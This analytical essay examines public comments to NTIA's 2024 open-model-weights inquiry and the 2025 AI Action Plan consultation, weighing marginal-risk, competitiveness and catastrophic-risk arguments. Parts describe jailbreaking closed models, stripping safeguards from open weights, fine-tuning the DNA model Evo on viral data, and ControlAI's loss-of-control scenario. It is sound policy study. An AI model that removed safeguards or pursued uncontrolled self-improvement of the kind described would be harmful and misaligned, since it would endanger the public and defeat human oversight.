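The published totals for this docket differ. NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), a study of the consultation by a George Washington University professor, counted 326 after removing duplicates. A few double submissions would account for the difference. The highest figure, 362, comes from *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of the comments published by the Open Source Initiative, an advocacy group that had filed one itself. The group doesn't explain the extra 30, which could be an error in one digit or comments that NTIA received but did not post.

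Aaronson's total is the most useful for percentages because she also sorted the comments by type of author.

| Type of commenter | Comments | Share of all 326 | Share of the 85 not from individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% | |
| Firms | 30 | 9% | 35% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% | 29% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% | 20% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% | 11% |
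| Others | 4 | 1% | 5% |

Firms and trade associations wrote 39 comments, which is 12 percent of the docket and 46 percent of the comments that didn't come from individuals. Most commenters answered only one or two of the 52 questions, according to Aaronson. Databricks, a data and AI company, was one of the few that answered all of them. A commenter's silence about severe risks is therefore still weak evidence of its views, even though NTIA asked about those risks.

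Most commenters supported open models, though many supporters also described possible risks. Individuals were especially supportive. Of the 241, 81 chose to be anonymous, although some gave their initials or their profession. A few sent tweets or artwork. Aaronson thinks most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, and she found few comments from ordinary consumers.

The public may well have disagreed with them. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. The pollsters had first summarised both sides of the debate, including the fear that bad actors could use such models to build biological weapons, which may have made people more cautious. But the gap is too wide to treat the docket as a sample of public opinion.

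### The marginal-risk argument, applied to biological weapons

Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his co-authors defined the marginal risk of open models for NTIA as the extent to which these models increase risk relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. NTIA quotes this definition in its report. The Open Source Initiative reports that researchers from Stanford and Princeton wanted federal policy to be based on this comparison, and that they also said open models increase innovation, transparency and competition.

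The comparison has to deal with one threat at a time, so an analyst begins by naming the threat precisely. "AI could help with biological weapons" covers very different cases. A novice who wants to copy a known pathogen needs different help from a trained scientist who wants to design a worse one, and NTIA treats the two as distinct risks.

The analyst then lists the barriers the novice already faces. NTIA notes that information about how to design a weapon may not be the highest of these. The novice would still have to obtain the materials and physically produce the pathogen, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Existing law also prohibits such weapons.

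The baseline is how far the novice could get without an open model. They could use books, search engines, or a closed model. They might "jailbreak" the closed model, which means wording requests so that it answers despite its safeguards. Titus had asked for this kind of baseline at the Senate's forum.

The analyst can estimate what openness adds only at this point. With the weights on their own computer, the novice could remove the safeguards, train the model further on specialised biological data and use it unmonitored. The marginal risk would be close to zero if they still got no further than with a search engine, but it might be large if the altered model could diagnose their failed experiments, because the model would then have lowered the barrier that was holding them back.

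NTIA's account of the evidence as of mid-2024 was inconsistent. In one passage it says that the difference between what open models can provide and what people can get from closed models or search engines "remains unclear", citing a test by the research organisation RAND. Shortly afterwards it says flatly that no current model, open or closed, offers any advantage over information on the internet. The endnote to that claim cites only a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The more cautious statement is better supported, and both describe the models of 2024.

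### What the argument disputes and what it leaves alone

A finding of almost no difference is evidence against the second premise, added danger, but it can be narrower than it looks because it depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people in a country could start an epidemic with only the internet, 14 could if they also had a closed model, and 15 could if they had an open one. Openness adds one person, while AI as a whole adds five. One is the right number for a rule about open weights, since restricting weights would not change what closed models allow. But citing that number to show that AI is safe would leave out the four people added by closed models.

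NTIA built this narrowness into its own test. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater for open models than for closed models of the same class.
- It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open models and goes beyond what already released models allow.

The third condition makes sense because a new rule can't affect weights that people have already downloaded. The condition also means that every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each enabled one more person to start an epidemic, none would add much risk over its predecessor, but together they would have enabled ten people. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

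Even a tiny increase in probability can matter if the event is severe enough. An added 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people means an average of 1,000 extra deaths a year. A commenter who calls the marginal risk small therefore has to state how much the probability increases and for what event.

The comparison hardly applies to loss of control, which NTIA discussed only in an endnote. It called this danger "as-yet speculative". It reasoned that AI systems would probably need abilities beyond any then known and more access to resources than people were giving them, and that the AI agents of the time could not complete complex, open-ended tasks on their own. If a commenter had made this argument, it would count as a direct dispute of the first premise, capability, but only for the systems of 2024. NTIA added that open models complicate the matter, because people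 can remove their safeguards and run them with more permissions than the developer intended. Its reasons also weaken as agents improve.

### Irreversible releases, removable safeguards and growing capability

Several commenters gave reasons for caution that survive even if the marginal risk of today's models is small.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, told NTIA that releasing weights is irreversible and that monitoring them afterwards is difficult. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, explained that people can also pass weights directly to one another. The French company Mistral had released a model this way, over a file-sharing network that no single party controls. GitHub, a site for sharing software, argued however that most things people post online remain obscure, so platforms still have some influence over which models spread. That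 influence would help against casual misuse but would do much less against a determined group that needs only one copy.

A government that wrongly restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction a year later, after some harm to researchers and startups, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. This is a good argument for testing models before release, though it doesn't by itself justify restricting models that have passed the tests.

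The second reason is that safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Bengio had made this point to senators, using Llama 2 as his example. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described a more worrying case to NTIA. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center argued that a developer's decision to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model is "far from final". It didn't claim that the altered Evo was dangerous.

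Defenders of openness can answer that people jailbreak closed models too. One method that researchers found for Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, which are closed. But a company running a closed model can notice misuse and respond. OpenAI told NTIA that controlling access had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. NTIA also noted that these hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available, which suggests that restricting open weights would not have stopped them.

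The third reason is that the increment may grow as models improve. NTIA acknowledged that most research concerns models that developers have already released, so proof of a serious danger might arrive only after a dangerous release. It proposed watching closed models for early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. How much warning this gives depends on the delay, and commenters disagreed about it:

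- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at around a year and a half.
- Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year after OpenAI's releases.
- Stability AI, which publishes open models, said it had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten.
- Meta, Hugging Face and the open-model research group EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure.

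An eight-month delay would leave an agency very little time to propose a rule, take comments and answer them. Companies on both sides of the debate had some reason to skew their estimates, but Stability AI's is notable because a short delay strengthens the case for acting early, and an open developer would not usually want to make that case.

Events soon after the inquiry weakened another assumption. In 2024 NTIA thought that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. By April 2025, Aaronson could point to two strong Chinese models that their developers described as open and had supposedly trained with less computing power. An American restriction would not have applied to either, which supports opponents' argument that restriction would be futile. It does not make open models less dangerous, since capable ones can come from places where American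 regulators have no authority.

The marginal-risk test sometimes counts against openness. NTIA applied it to sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, and found that open models increased the risk beyond that of both closed models and older tools, because anyone could cheaply produce realistic images in large numbers. The evidence was strong because the harm was already happening. There is much less evidence to use when applying the test to a catastrophe that has never happened.

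### Sixteen submissions

The table codes passages that NTIA quoted in its endnotes or that the Open Source Initiative or Aaronson quoted or summarised. Words in quotation marks are the commenters' own. As before, the table can't show that a commenter didn't make an argument.

| Commenter | Argument | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and co-authors | Consider how far open models raise risk above closed models or search engines | Marginal-risk |
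| Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme | Replace "vague discussions" of open models' risks with study of the marginal risk | Marginal-risk |
| Databricks | Benefits "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", so allow open weights "even at the frontier level" | Marginal-risk |
| GitHub | Compare with closed models, books and internet search; the evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions" | Marginal-risk |
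| Partnership on AI | Focus on marginal risk, but release is irreversible | Marginal-risk |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Consider marginal risk; users can add dangerous abilities after release | Marginal-risk |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Focus on marginal risk and on sound science, not unsubstantiated concerns | Marginal-risk, possibly bare dismissal |
| International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre | Demand solid evidence, so as not to react to sensationalised or unfounded fears | Possibly bare dismissal |
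| R Street, a think tank | Arbitrary limits on open systems could cost competitive advantage | Competitiveness |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Restrictions would not reduce risk and would harm innovation and U.S. competitiveness | Cost, competitiveness |
| EleutherAI | Restrictions are a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit | Cost |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Distrust general claims about open models' risks, especially from AI companies avoiding competition | None |
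| SIIA, a software trade association | Regulate by risk, considering the degree and type of openness | None |
| Engine, a non-profit that speaks for startups | Regulate by how people use AI, whether the model is open or closed | None |
| OpenAI | Both kinds of release can be safe; closed release let it fix problems it found later | None |
| The Future Society, a non-profit | Set risk categories and thresholds, but avoid overly restrictive policies | None |

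None of these passages affirms the catastrophic risk or directly disputes it as a whole. The Open Source Initiative called the comments it chose "compelling" and summarised 31 of them without mentioning biological weapons or loss of control. It left out comments from the Johns Hopkins center and the Center for AI Policy, which would have made the docket look less favourable to openness.

Commenters coded as making marginal-risk arguments disagree with one another about policy. Databricks used marginal risk to argue for allowing open weights at the frontier, while the Johns Hopkins center used it alongside a warning about viruses. A count of these arguments would therefore be a poor measure of scepticism about danger, and an even worse one of opposition to rules.

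Databricks came closest to judging the danger itself. It conceded that open models carry some marginal risk and claimed that the benefits are larger. To dispute catastrophic risk, it would have to explain why the added risk is small even where millions of lives are at stake, and its sentence includes no such explanation. GitHub's claim that the evidence doesn't justify restrictions is more modest, because GitHub could still expect stronger evidence later.

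Whether the two possible dismissals count as dismissals depends on which fears the writers had in mind. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the Chamber objected to unsubstantiated concerns that open models increase risks to society, which could include anything from fraud to a pandemic. The law and economics center's reference to unfounded fears is equally unspecific. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had directly disputed the risk in his statement to senators three months before the firm commented to NTIA. In the summary of its comment, the firm instead complains that large AI companies exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competitors, much as Ng had argued.

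Some commenters made a more sweeping legal objection, arguing that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. This is an extreme jurisdiction argument, because if it succeeded, Congress and the agencies might be unable to restrict weights no matter how dangerous the model was.

### NTIA's July 2024 conclusion

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and even promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers and officials from gathering the evidence they lacked.

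Monitoring meant collecting evidence about each risk, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting if a threshold was crossed. The government might compel audits of some models, including closed ones. It could also restrict access to weights if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. NTIA thought such restrictions would heavily burden the open-model community and should require significant evidence, but it repeated in its press release that they remained possible "if warranted".

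An appendix to the report shows how a threshold might work for the risk that a model helps a novice make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and where the person could get the materials. If it takes a specialised doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If an average adult could do it, even if the materials had to come from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would consider restricting models. In cases between these two, it might restrict the materials instead. NTIA offered these thresholds as an illustration, not a recommendation.

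The scheme answers the complaint that marginal-risk reasoning always ends in inaction, because it specifies in advance what finding would change the policy. Its practical weakness is that, by NTIA's own account, the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond effectively. The plan also relies on officials noticing a dangerous ability in a closed model early enough to act before an open model matches it.

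The report didn't fully support either side of the argument about catastrophe. Sceptics could quote its finding that the evidence didn't support restrictions, but it also warned that the evidence might come too late.

### Did NTIA ignore the comments?

Aaronson accuses the agency of barely referring to the comments in its report, and writes in her summary that the report included no details about the public response. She compares the process to talking to a brick wall.

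The report doesn't support Aaronson's claim as she states it. NTIA says that its findings rest "in large part" on the comments and on meetings with interested parties. In the first 61 endnotes alone, it names 30 commenters and quotes most of them. In one endnote, it quotes 17 on marginal risk. In another, it gives the conflicting estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, then uses "But see" to introduce those who doubted that anyone could estimate the lag. In the main text, NTIA discusses the First Amendment argument and OpenAI's account of the hackers. A reader who skipped the endnotes would miss most of this, which may explain Aaronson's impression.

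A narrower version of her complaint is correct. NTIA never says how many commenters took each position. It claims commenters "generally agreed" on using marginal risk and supports this with the 17 quotations, which represent about 5 percent of the comments it received. It cites nobody who disagreed, so readers can't tell whether there was no dissent or NTIA left it out.

Individuals have the most reason to complain. They wrote 74 percent of the docket, but only one of the 30 commenters in those endnotes, Michael Weinberg, appears to have written simply as an individual. The rest are companies, associations, non-profits and groups of researchers. An agency looking for technical evidence might reasonably prefer such sources, and it had no legal duty to answer anyone. But a private citizen reading the report would have found little sign that comments like theirs mattered.

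It is also hard to show that the comments changed NTIA's mind. Aaronson quotes a speech that Alan Davidson, who led the agency, gave on 21 March 2024, six days before the docket closed. Davidson said the agency had already learned the importance of focusing on marginal risk. NTIA had also asked for the comparison in its original questions, so the agreement it found partly reflects how it worded those questions.

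Aaronson tried to ask the staff how they had used the comments. They agreed to talk to her in October 2024 and then cancelled. At least one commenter, New America's Open Technology Institute, was satisfied with the outcome. In its statement *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), issued the day the report was published, policy director Prem Trivedi welcomed the report's broad approach. The institute had asked NTIA to study marginal risk, and NTIA had done so.

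## The 2025 AI Action Plan consultation: who wrote and how the comments were counted

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first week back in office, ending the policy behind NTIA's open-weight inquiry. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain, and there are about seven times as many published responses as NTIA received in 2023. Several teams have used software to sort the responses, but no published count appears to show how many people raised catastrophic risk or how many disputed it.

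### What the White House asked and who replied

OSTP ran its request for information through NITRD and the National Science Foundation from 6 February to 15 March 2025. It asked for priority actions that would sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies unnecessary burdens. Neither stated aim mentioned catastrophe. But the order's policy statement, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also mentions "human flourishing" and national security, so a commenter who feared AI-designed weapons could have raised them as a security matter.

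The government published 10,068 responses on 24 April. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, counts 9,313 from individuals, about 93 percent. IAPP counts 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and state or local governments. The two counts add up to the published total, probably because both analyses relied on the respondent types listed on NITRD's page.

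Individuals wrote a much smaller share of the text than of the comments. *Listening at Scale* (Meyers 2025), a Microsoft employee's demonstration of the company's language-model tools, puts the whole set at about 4.5 million words. A model rated 86 percent of the responses as negative, and these averaged 227 words. The remaining 14 percent therefore averaged roughly 1,800 words and made up more than half of the text. Meyers found that institutions generally wrote longer and less negative responses than individuals did.

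### What individuals wrote about

IFP found that about 95 percent of the responses from individuals concerned AI and copyright, many with a focus on artists. IAPP likewise reports that nearly all the individuals were worried about copyright infringement in the training of AI models. About 40 percent of the individuals gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym. IFP judged over 90 percent of the individuals' responses to be extremely short, negative and without substance.

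Organised letter-writing may explain part of this. Tran and colleagues print two nearly identical letters from the animation industry, probably from this consultation. In both, the writers accuse OpenAI and Google of a "recent demand to create special carve outs in copyright law" and say that AI companies took their work without consent or payment. They seem to have been answering the companies more than the government. NITRD removed duplicates, but it could have missed letters with small differences like these.

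Objecting to a copyright exemption for AI companies means defending a rule, so most of the individuals probably did not oppose regulation. A letter that discusses only copyright counts as silent on catastrophic risk, not as an other-harms argument.

Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses from individuals that were hard to classify because they strongly opposed AI without offering detailed policy proposals. Many writers dismissed AI as overhyped and described its use of creative work as theft. They also feared job losses, environmental damage and threats to national security, and called for stricter regulation or even a halt to development.

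Calling AI "overhyped" could mean denying the first premise of the catastrophic-risk argument, that developers will soon build systems capable of mass harm. But these writers wanted more regulation. A search for comments that doubt AI's abilities would therefore return supporters of regulation as well as opponents, and counting every doubter as an opponent would overstate how many opponents dispute the risk.

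*From Individual Voices to Collective Insight* (Meyers, 2025) gives a different picture of what individuals wanted. Meyers used a Microsoft tool that links related ideas across documents, and asked it for the key trends among individual respondents. Its answer emphasised privacy, followed by job losses and a "surprising number" of suggestions about education, the environment and transparency. Creative rights came up only as one of several subjects that provoked emotional responses.

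IFP's result is the better guide to how common each subject was. Meyers' tool used a little over 800 documents that it selected as relevant, not a random sample, and it grouped ideas by how closely they were connected rather than how often they appeared. It also split his question into five narrower ones before searching. One covered privacy and intellectual property, another covered education and environmental sustainability, and none covered extinction or loss of human control, so the answer partly reflects the tool's own wording.

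### Harvard's six worldviews

At Harvard, Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to assign each submission in the full set a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six.

| Label | What the model had to look for |
|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Emphasis on speed, innovation, deregulation and competitiveness |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Ethical development, with fairness, accountability and transparency |
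| Open AI Innovator | Support for open-source AI, open data and public access |
| Safety Advocate | Priority for minimising long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| Public Interest AI | Concern for public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset in global competition and defence |

The model discarded 485 responses. The remaining 9,583 consisted of 16 from large technology firms, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society". They received 18,703 labels, two for every response except the 463 hostile ones, which had only one valid label each.

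The civil society group includes private citizens, universities, governments, banks and every trade association, so it contains both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties organisation. If all 265 responses from technology firms came from organisations, at most 490 of the 755 organisations are in the civil society group, and individuals make up about 95 percent of it.

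Carvão and colleagues describe civil society as concerned with equity, accountability and democratic safeguards, largely from the organisations' submissions they read, but their percentages for the same group mostly reflect short letters about copyright. They told the model to prefer the category Public Interest AI when a writer focused on rights, consent or creative access, which probably moved many artists into it. They also call the responses a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but people chose whether to write, and about 95 percent of the individuals wrote about the same subject.

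The share labelled Safety Advocate would be the paper's closest measure of concern about catastrophe, but the text gives no percentage for it. Carvão and colleagues say this group is smaller than the others and that advocacy for safety is largely absent from the technology industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. They present the worldviews in charts and have released the model's output as a public data file.

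Even an exact percentage would be a poor estimate of how many people feared catastrophe. The model could apply the label too broadly, because its instructions listed "AI safety" and "safe deployment" as typical phrases, which people also use when discussing ordinary faults. Carvão and colleagues, in their own reading, class the chipmaker Intel as a Safety Advocate for recommending hardware that protects data and tools that trace where content came from, though someone could recommend both without believing that AI could kill millions of people.

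The limit of two labels could also hide concern about catastrophe. An illustrator who wrote three paragraphs about copyright, two about fairness and one about extinction would probably be labelled Public Interest AI and Responsible AI Advocate, and the results would not show that the comment mentioned extinction.

No label covers people who dispute the risk. Suppose one company argues that AI can't help terrorists because laboratory work is too difficult, and another only asks the government to cut red tape. Both would probably be labeled Accelerationists. A writer who supports regulation but doubts that AI could become dangerous would fall into another category, such as Public Interest AI.

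The scheme is no better at counting the other arguments. Complaints about compliance costs and complaints about state laws can both get the Accelerationist label. The instructions for that label list "compete with China" as a typical phrase, but a later instruction assigns comments about American leadership in international competition to National Security Hawk, so competitiveness arguments could get either label. Some National Security Hawks also want more regulation of AI exports.

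The reliability of the model's worldview labels is also uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini agreed roughly 85 percent of the time in an initial comparison, but Carvão and colleagues then revised the instructions to reduce errors and report no new agreement rate. They corrected a few mistakes in the institution types by hand but report no comparison of the worldview labels with human judgments.

Harvard's model discarded 485 responses, about 5 percent of the total, including the "huckster scam" comment and perhaps some bare dismissals of catastrophic risk. IFP judged more than 8,300 individuals' responses non-substantive, about 17 times as many. The two teams disagreed this much because "substantive" has no fixed meaning.

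### Recommendations and topics

IFP concentrated on what organisations asked the government to do. It identified 721 submissions from organisations, compared with IAPP's 755, and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, or between six and seven per organisation. It then grouped these into 20 topics and allowed a recommendation to have more than one. The most popular topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP gives totals for the eight topics closest to its own work:

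| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open source | 156 | 3% |

"Evidence of risks" is the topic most closely related to catastrophic risk. It covers proposals for standard tests of AI models, incident reporting, research into how models reach their outputs, and plans for how government should respond as evidence of a threat grows. A person worried about extinction could ask for any of these, but so could a hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic tool works. The 13 percent is a share of recommendations, and one organisation may have made several, so it doesn't show how many organisations were worried about risk of any kind.

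IFP's method also leaves out the reasons people gave. If a trade association wrote that fears of AI-made weapons are unfounded and that Congress should therefore override state laws, the database would include the recommendation to override state laws but probably not the claim about weapons, because that claim is not a request for action. Someone could use the database to find organisations opposed to regulation, but would have to read their submissions to see why.

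IFP found that developers of the most advanced AI, the companies best placed to discuss catastrophe, tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement with other countries, while avoiding subjects such as ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. This is consistent with companies passing over the danger, but it is a tendency among very few companies, and a company that asks for nothing on a subject may still have discussed it.

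The recommendations on export controls show why a count of references to rivals would be misleading. Most of the 194 were for stronger or more effective controls, including new restrictions on certain chips, so that the United States would keep its lead. Many others were for lighter controls to protect American companies, and only these were competitiveness arguments.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. It compared the topics that different types of respondent discussed, and then compared those topics with the final Action Plan. Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's impact on life, while other respondents were more interested in how AI would develop.

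Their result fits IFP's account of the individuals and doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of what each person meant. But topic modelling is badly suited to finding disputes about risk, because it groups comments by their words rather than their meaning. One person who writes that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction and another who writes that it won't would use many of the same words, so the method could easily place both under one topic.

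### Comparisons with the final plan

The White House published its 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP compared it with the 755 comments from organisations and described the main similarities and differences, but gave no count for any theme. Many organisations had asked for investment in AI education, energy and data centres, and for cooperation between government and business, and the plan includes all of these.

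Other parts went beyond what most organisations had emphasised. Only a few of them had made "woke AI" a priority, but the administration issued an executive order about it alongside the plan. The administration also told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funds.

IAPP found that the plan omitted three of the organisations' common priorities: guidance on copyright, federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It also reported that organisations were split between promoting innovation and adding federal guardrails, but that even those closer to the administration's position recognised some need for guardrails. Organisations that complained about burdens should therefore not all be counted as opponents of all rules.

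"High-risk" here refers to the kind of framework used in the EU's AI Act, which covers uses such as hiring. It doesn't mean catastrophic. IAPP doesn't list extinction, mass death or loss of human control among the organisations' common themes. This is weak evidence that few of them made catastrophe a main subject, because IAPP was describing broad trends and could have left out an argument that dozens of organisations made.

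Karakanta and colleagues concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflects individuals' concerns less. IAPP's finding supports this, since nearly every individual raised copyright and the plan doesn't mention it. But the plan's overlap with companies' concerns doesn't prove that they persuaded the White House, because the administration had announced its aims before anyone commented, and companies had good reason to frame their requests around those aims. Tran and colleagues make a similar point, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't establish that the group captured the regulator.

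### How many comments mention catastrophe

The figures above don't show what share of responses mention catastrophe, or even set a useful upper limit. If about 95 percent of individuals wrote about copyright, only around 470 wrote entirely about other subjects, but any of the rest could also have mentioned extinction. The share is above zero, because Zack Davis, the programmer who asked for reporting rules, warned that humans could lose control of AI.

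Some of the work for a proper count has been done. Meyers had a language model list the key risks in every response, although neither of his two posts reports how often each risk appeared. Carvão and colleagues built their released file from a format that includes a one-sentence justification for each response's labels. Searching these summaries would be quick, but a summary of a long filing could easily omit its only paragraph on catastrophe, so someone would have to check the original documents.

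One person could also read the whole set, which Meyers estimates would take eight to ten weeks. A researcher could instead read all 755 responses from organisations and a random sample of 300 from individuals. If 1 percent of individuals had mentioned catastrophe, the sample would include no such response only about 5 percent of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that the true share was below 1 percent.

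## The 2025 AI Action Plan consultation: what organisations argued

An organisation's own words often explain why it opposed a rule, which a count of topics can't show. Many organisations published their AI Action Plan submissions, or summaries of them, in March 2025, weeks before the government released the full set. The best-known companies wrote mostly about state laws, China and cost. Two nonprofits told the White House that AI threatens humanity's survival, and an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future gave reasons to doubt it. These organisations chose to publish, or journalists chose to quote them, so their submissions can't be used to estimate how common each view was among all 755 organisations.

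### State laws and China

OpenAI's (2025) first proposal was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in US states that year and warned that this "patchwork" could slow innovation and weaken American leadership. But most bills never become law, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many of these would pass or how much they would slow innovation.

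OpenAI also argued that state laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would let Chinese developers escape much of the burden. It cited R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, although it rated R1's reasoning as at best on par with several American models.

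OpenAI proposed replacing state rules with a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department. Participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to guard against mass-casualty harms, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI was therefore asking for relief from the kind of state law most concerned with catastrophe, but it did not argue that the danger was small or that companies' own precautions were enough.

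Parts of OpenAI's submission support the argument for catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It said the time computers typically take to beat humans on a new test had fallen from 20 years to one or two, and it saw no reason for progress to stop soon. This is evidence for the first premise, capability. OpenAI also wanted the government to help companies reduce national security risks that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That comes close to the second premise, added danger, but OpenAI never described how bad such an attack could be.

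Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) made a similar case. It called preemption of state laws on frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" while often ignoring the costs of misguided regulation. Google didn't say which risks it meant or call them unlikely, so its complaint is about the costs of regulation and doesn't clearly dismiss catastrophic risk. Google also asked the government to support research at national laboratories on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

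Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared several submissions, reports that Google opposed some mandatory disclosures because they "could provide a roadmap" for getting around an AI system's safeguards. This objection makes sense only if malicious people would use the information, so Google was using part of the third premise, that some people will try to misuse AI, to argue against the requirements.

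Meta argued that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds", according to *America crafts an AI action plan*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. The article points out that Meta didn't mention researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. Their work complicates Meta's argument, because anything an American company releases openly is available to its rivals too. Meta may be right that American models would spread American standards, but officials would have to weigh that influence against the help given to a foreign military.

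The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, told the White House that existing federal laws already cover many uses of AI. It wanted "strong preemption" and warned that reporting requirements could become onerous. The Center for Data Innovation also objected to state regulation, and for that reason wanted to keep the federal AI Safety Institute. It argued that without federal standards for AI safety, states would respond to the risks with conflicting rules of their own.

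### Startups and "speculative fear"

Investors argued mostly about the cost of compliance. True Ventures had called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, a summary of the submission from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that some startups have no lawyer on staff, so complex legal frameworks and reporting requirements would make it harder for them to compete with large platforms.

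This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on which companies a rule covers. A reporting duty for every company that builds AI would hurt a ten-person startup, while one that applied only above a very high threshold of computing power would mostly affect companies that can afford lawyers. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't discuss thresholds in the summary.

The submission's summary uses the phrase "speculative fear" when arguing that government should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it. It does not specify the fear, but the phrase probably includes catastrophe, since fears of catastrophe had motivated many of the proposed rules on model development. The surrounding sentences explain why rules on developers would be costly or ineffective, but not why the fear is speculative. The summary is therefore probably a bare dismissal, though the code would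 change to direct dispute if the full submission gives a reason anywhere.

R Street Institute, which favours limited government, objected to treating innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of hypothetical harms from products that nobody had yet built or widely deployed. It welcomed the new administration's approach as a correction to four years of what it considered "fear-based" debate. Like a16z, it didn't say whether those harms included mass death.

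As an alternative to new rules, R Street listed product recalls, civil rights law, the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and lawsuits as existing ways to deal with harm. It also suggested a "learning period moratorium", during which Congress would limit new AI rules at every level of government. It cited as precedents a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from overregulating commercial human spaceflight.

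These remedies could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, because officials could observe the harm, withdraw the product and compensate the victims. They would do much less about an epidemic, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. R Street's position therefore depends on mistakes being correctable. It didn't directly address the fifth premise of the catastrophic-risk argument, that the first disaster might be too large to learn from.

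In its comment, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, emphasised that efforts to combat ideological bias in AI could stifle experimentation and that new tariffs would make American leadership harder to achieve. Neither point has much to do with catastrophe. Cato was responding to policies the administration was pursuing or considering, which did not include restricting AI to prevent extinction.

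### Organisations that affirmed the danger

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) contains one of the clearest affirmations. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought AGI might be only two to four years away. It described a sequence of steps from there to catastrophe:

1. Companies build AI that can do the work of AI researchers.
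2. They hand much of their research to it, as several have said they intend to.
3. The AI develops more capable successors, and human researchers rapidly lose relevance.
4. The result is superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, which no company or country controls.

ControlAI supported the first two steps with the companies' public statements and its conversations with current and former employees. It gave less support for the last step. It wrote that nobody knows how to understand such a system or make it loyal, which would make the system dangerous, but it moved quickly from there to "we will all be dead". An opponent could accept that companies will automate research and still doubt that people would lose control so completely.

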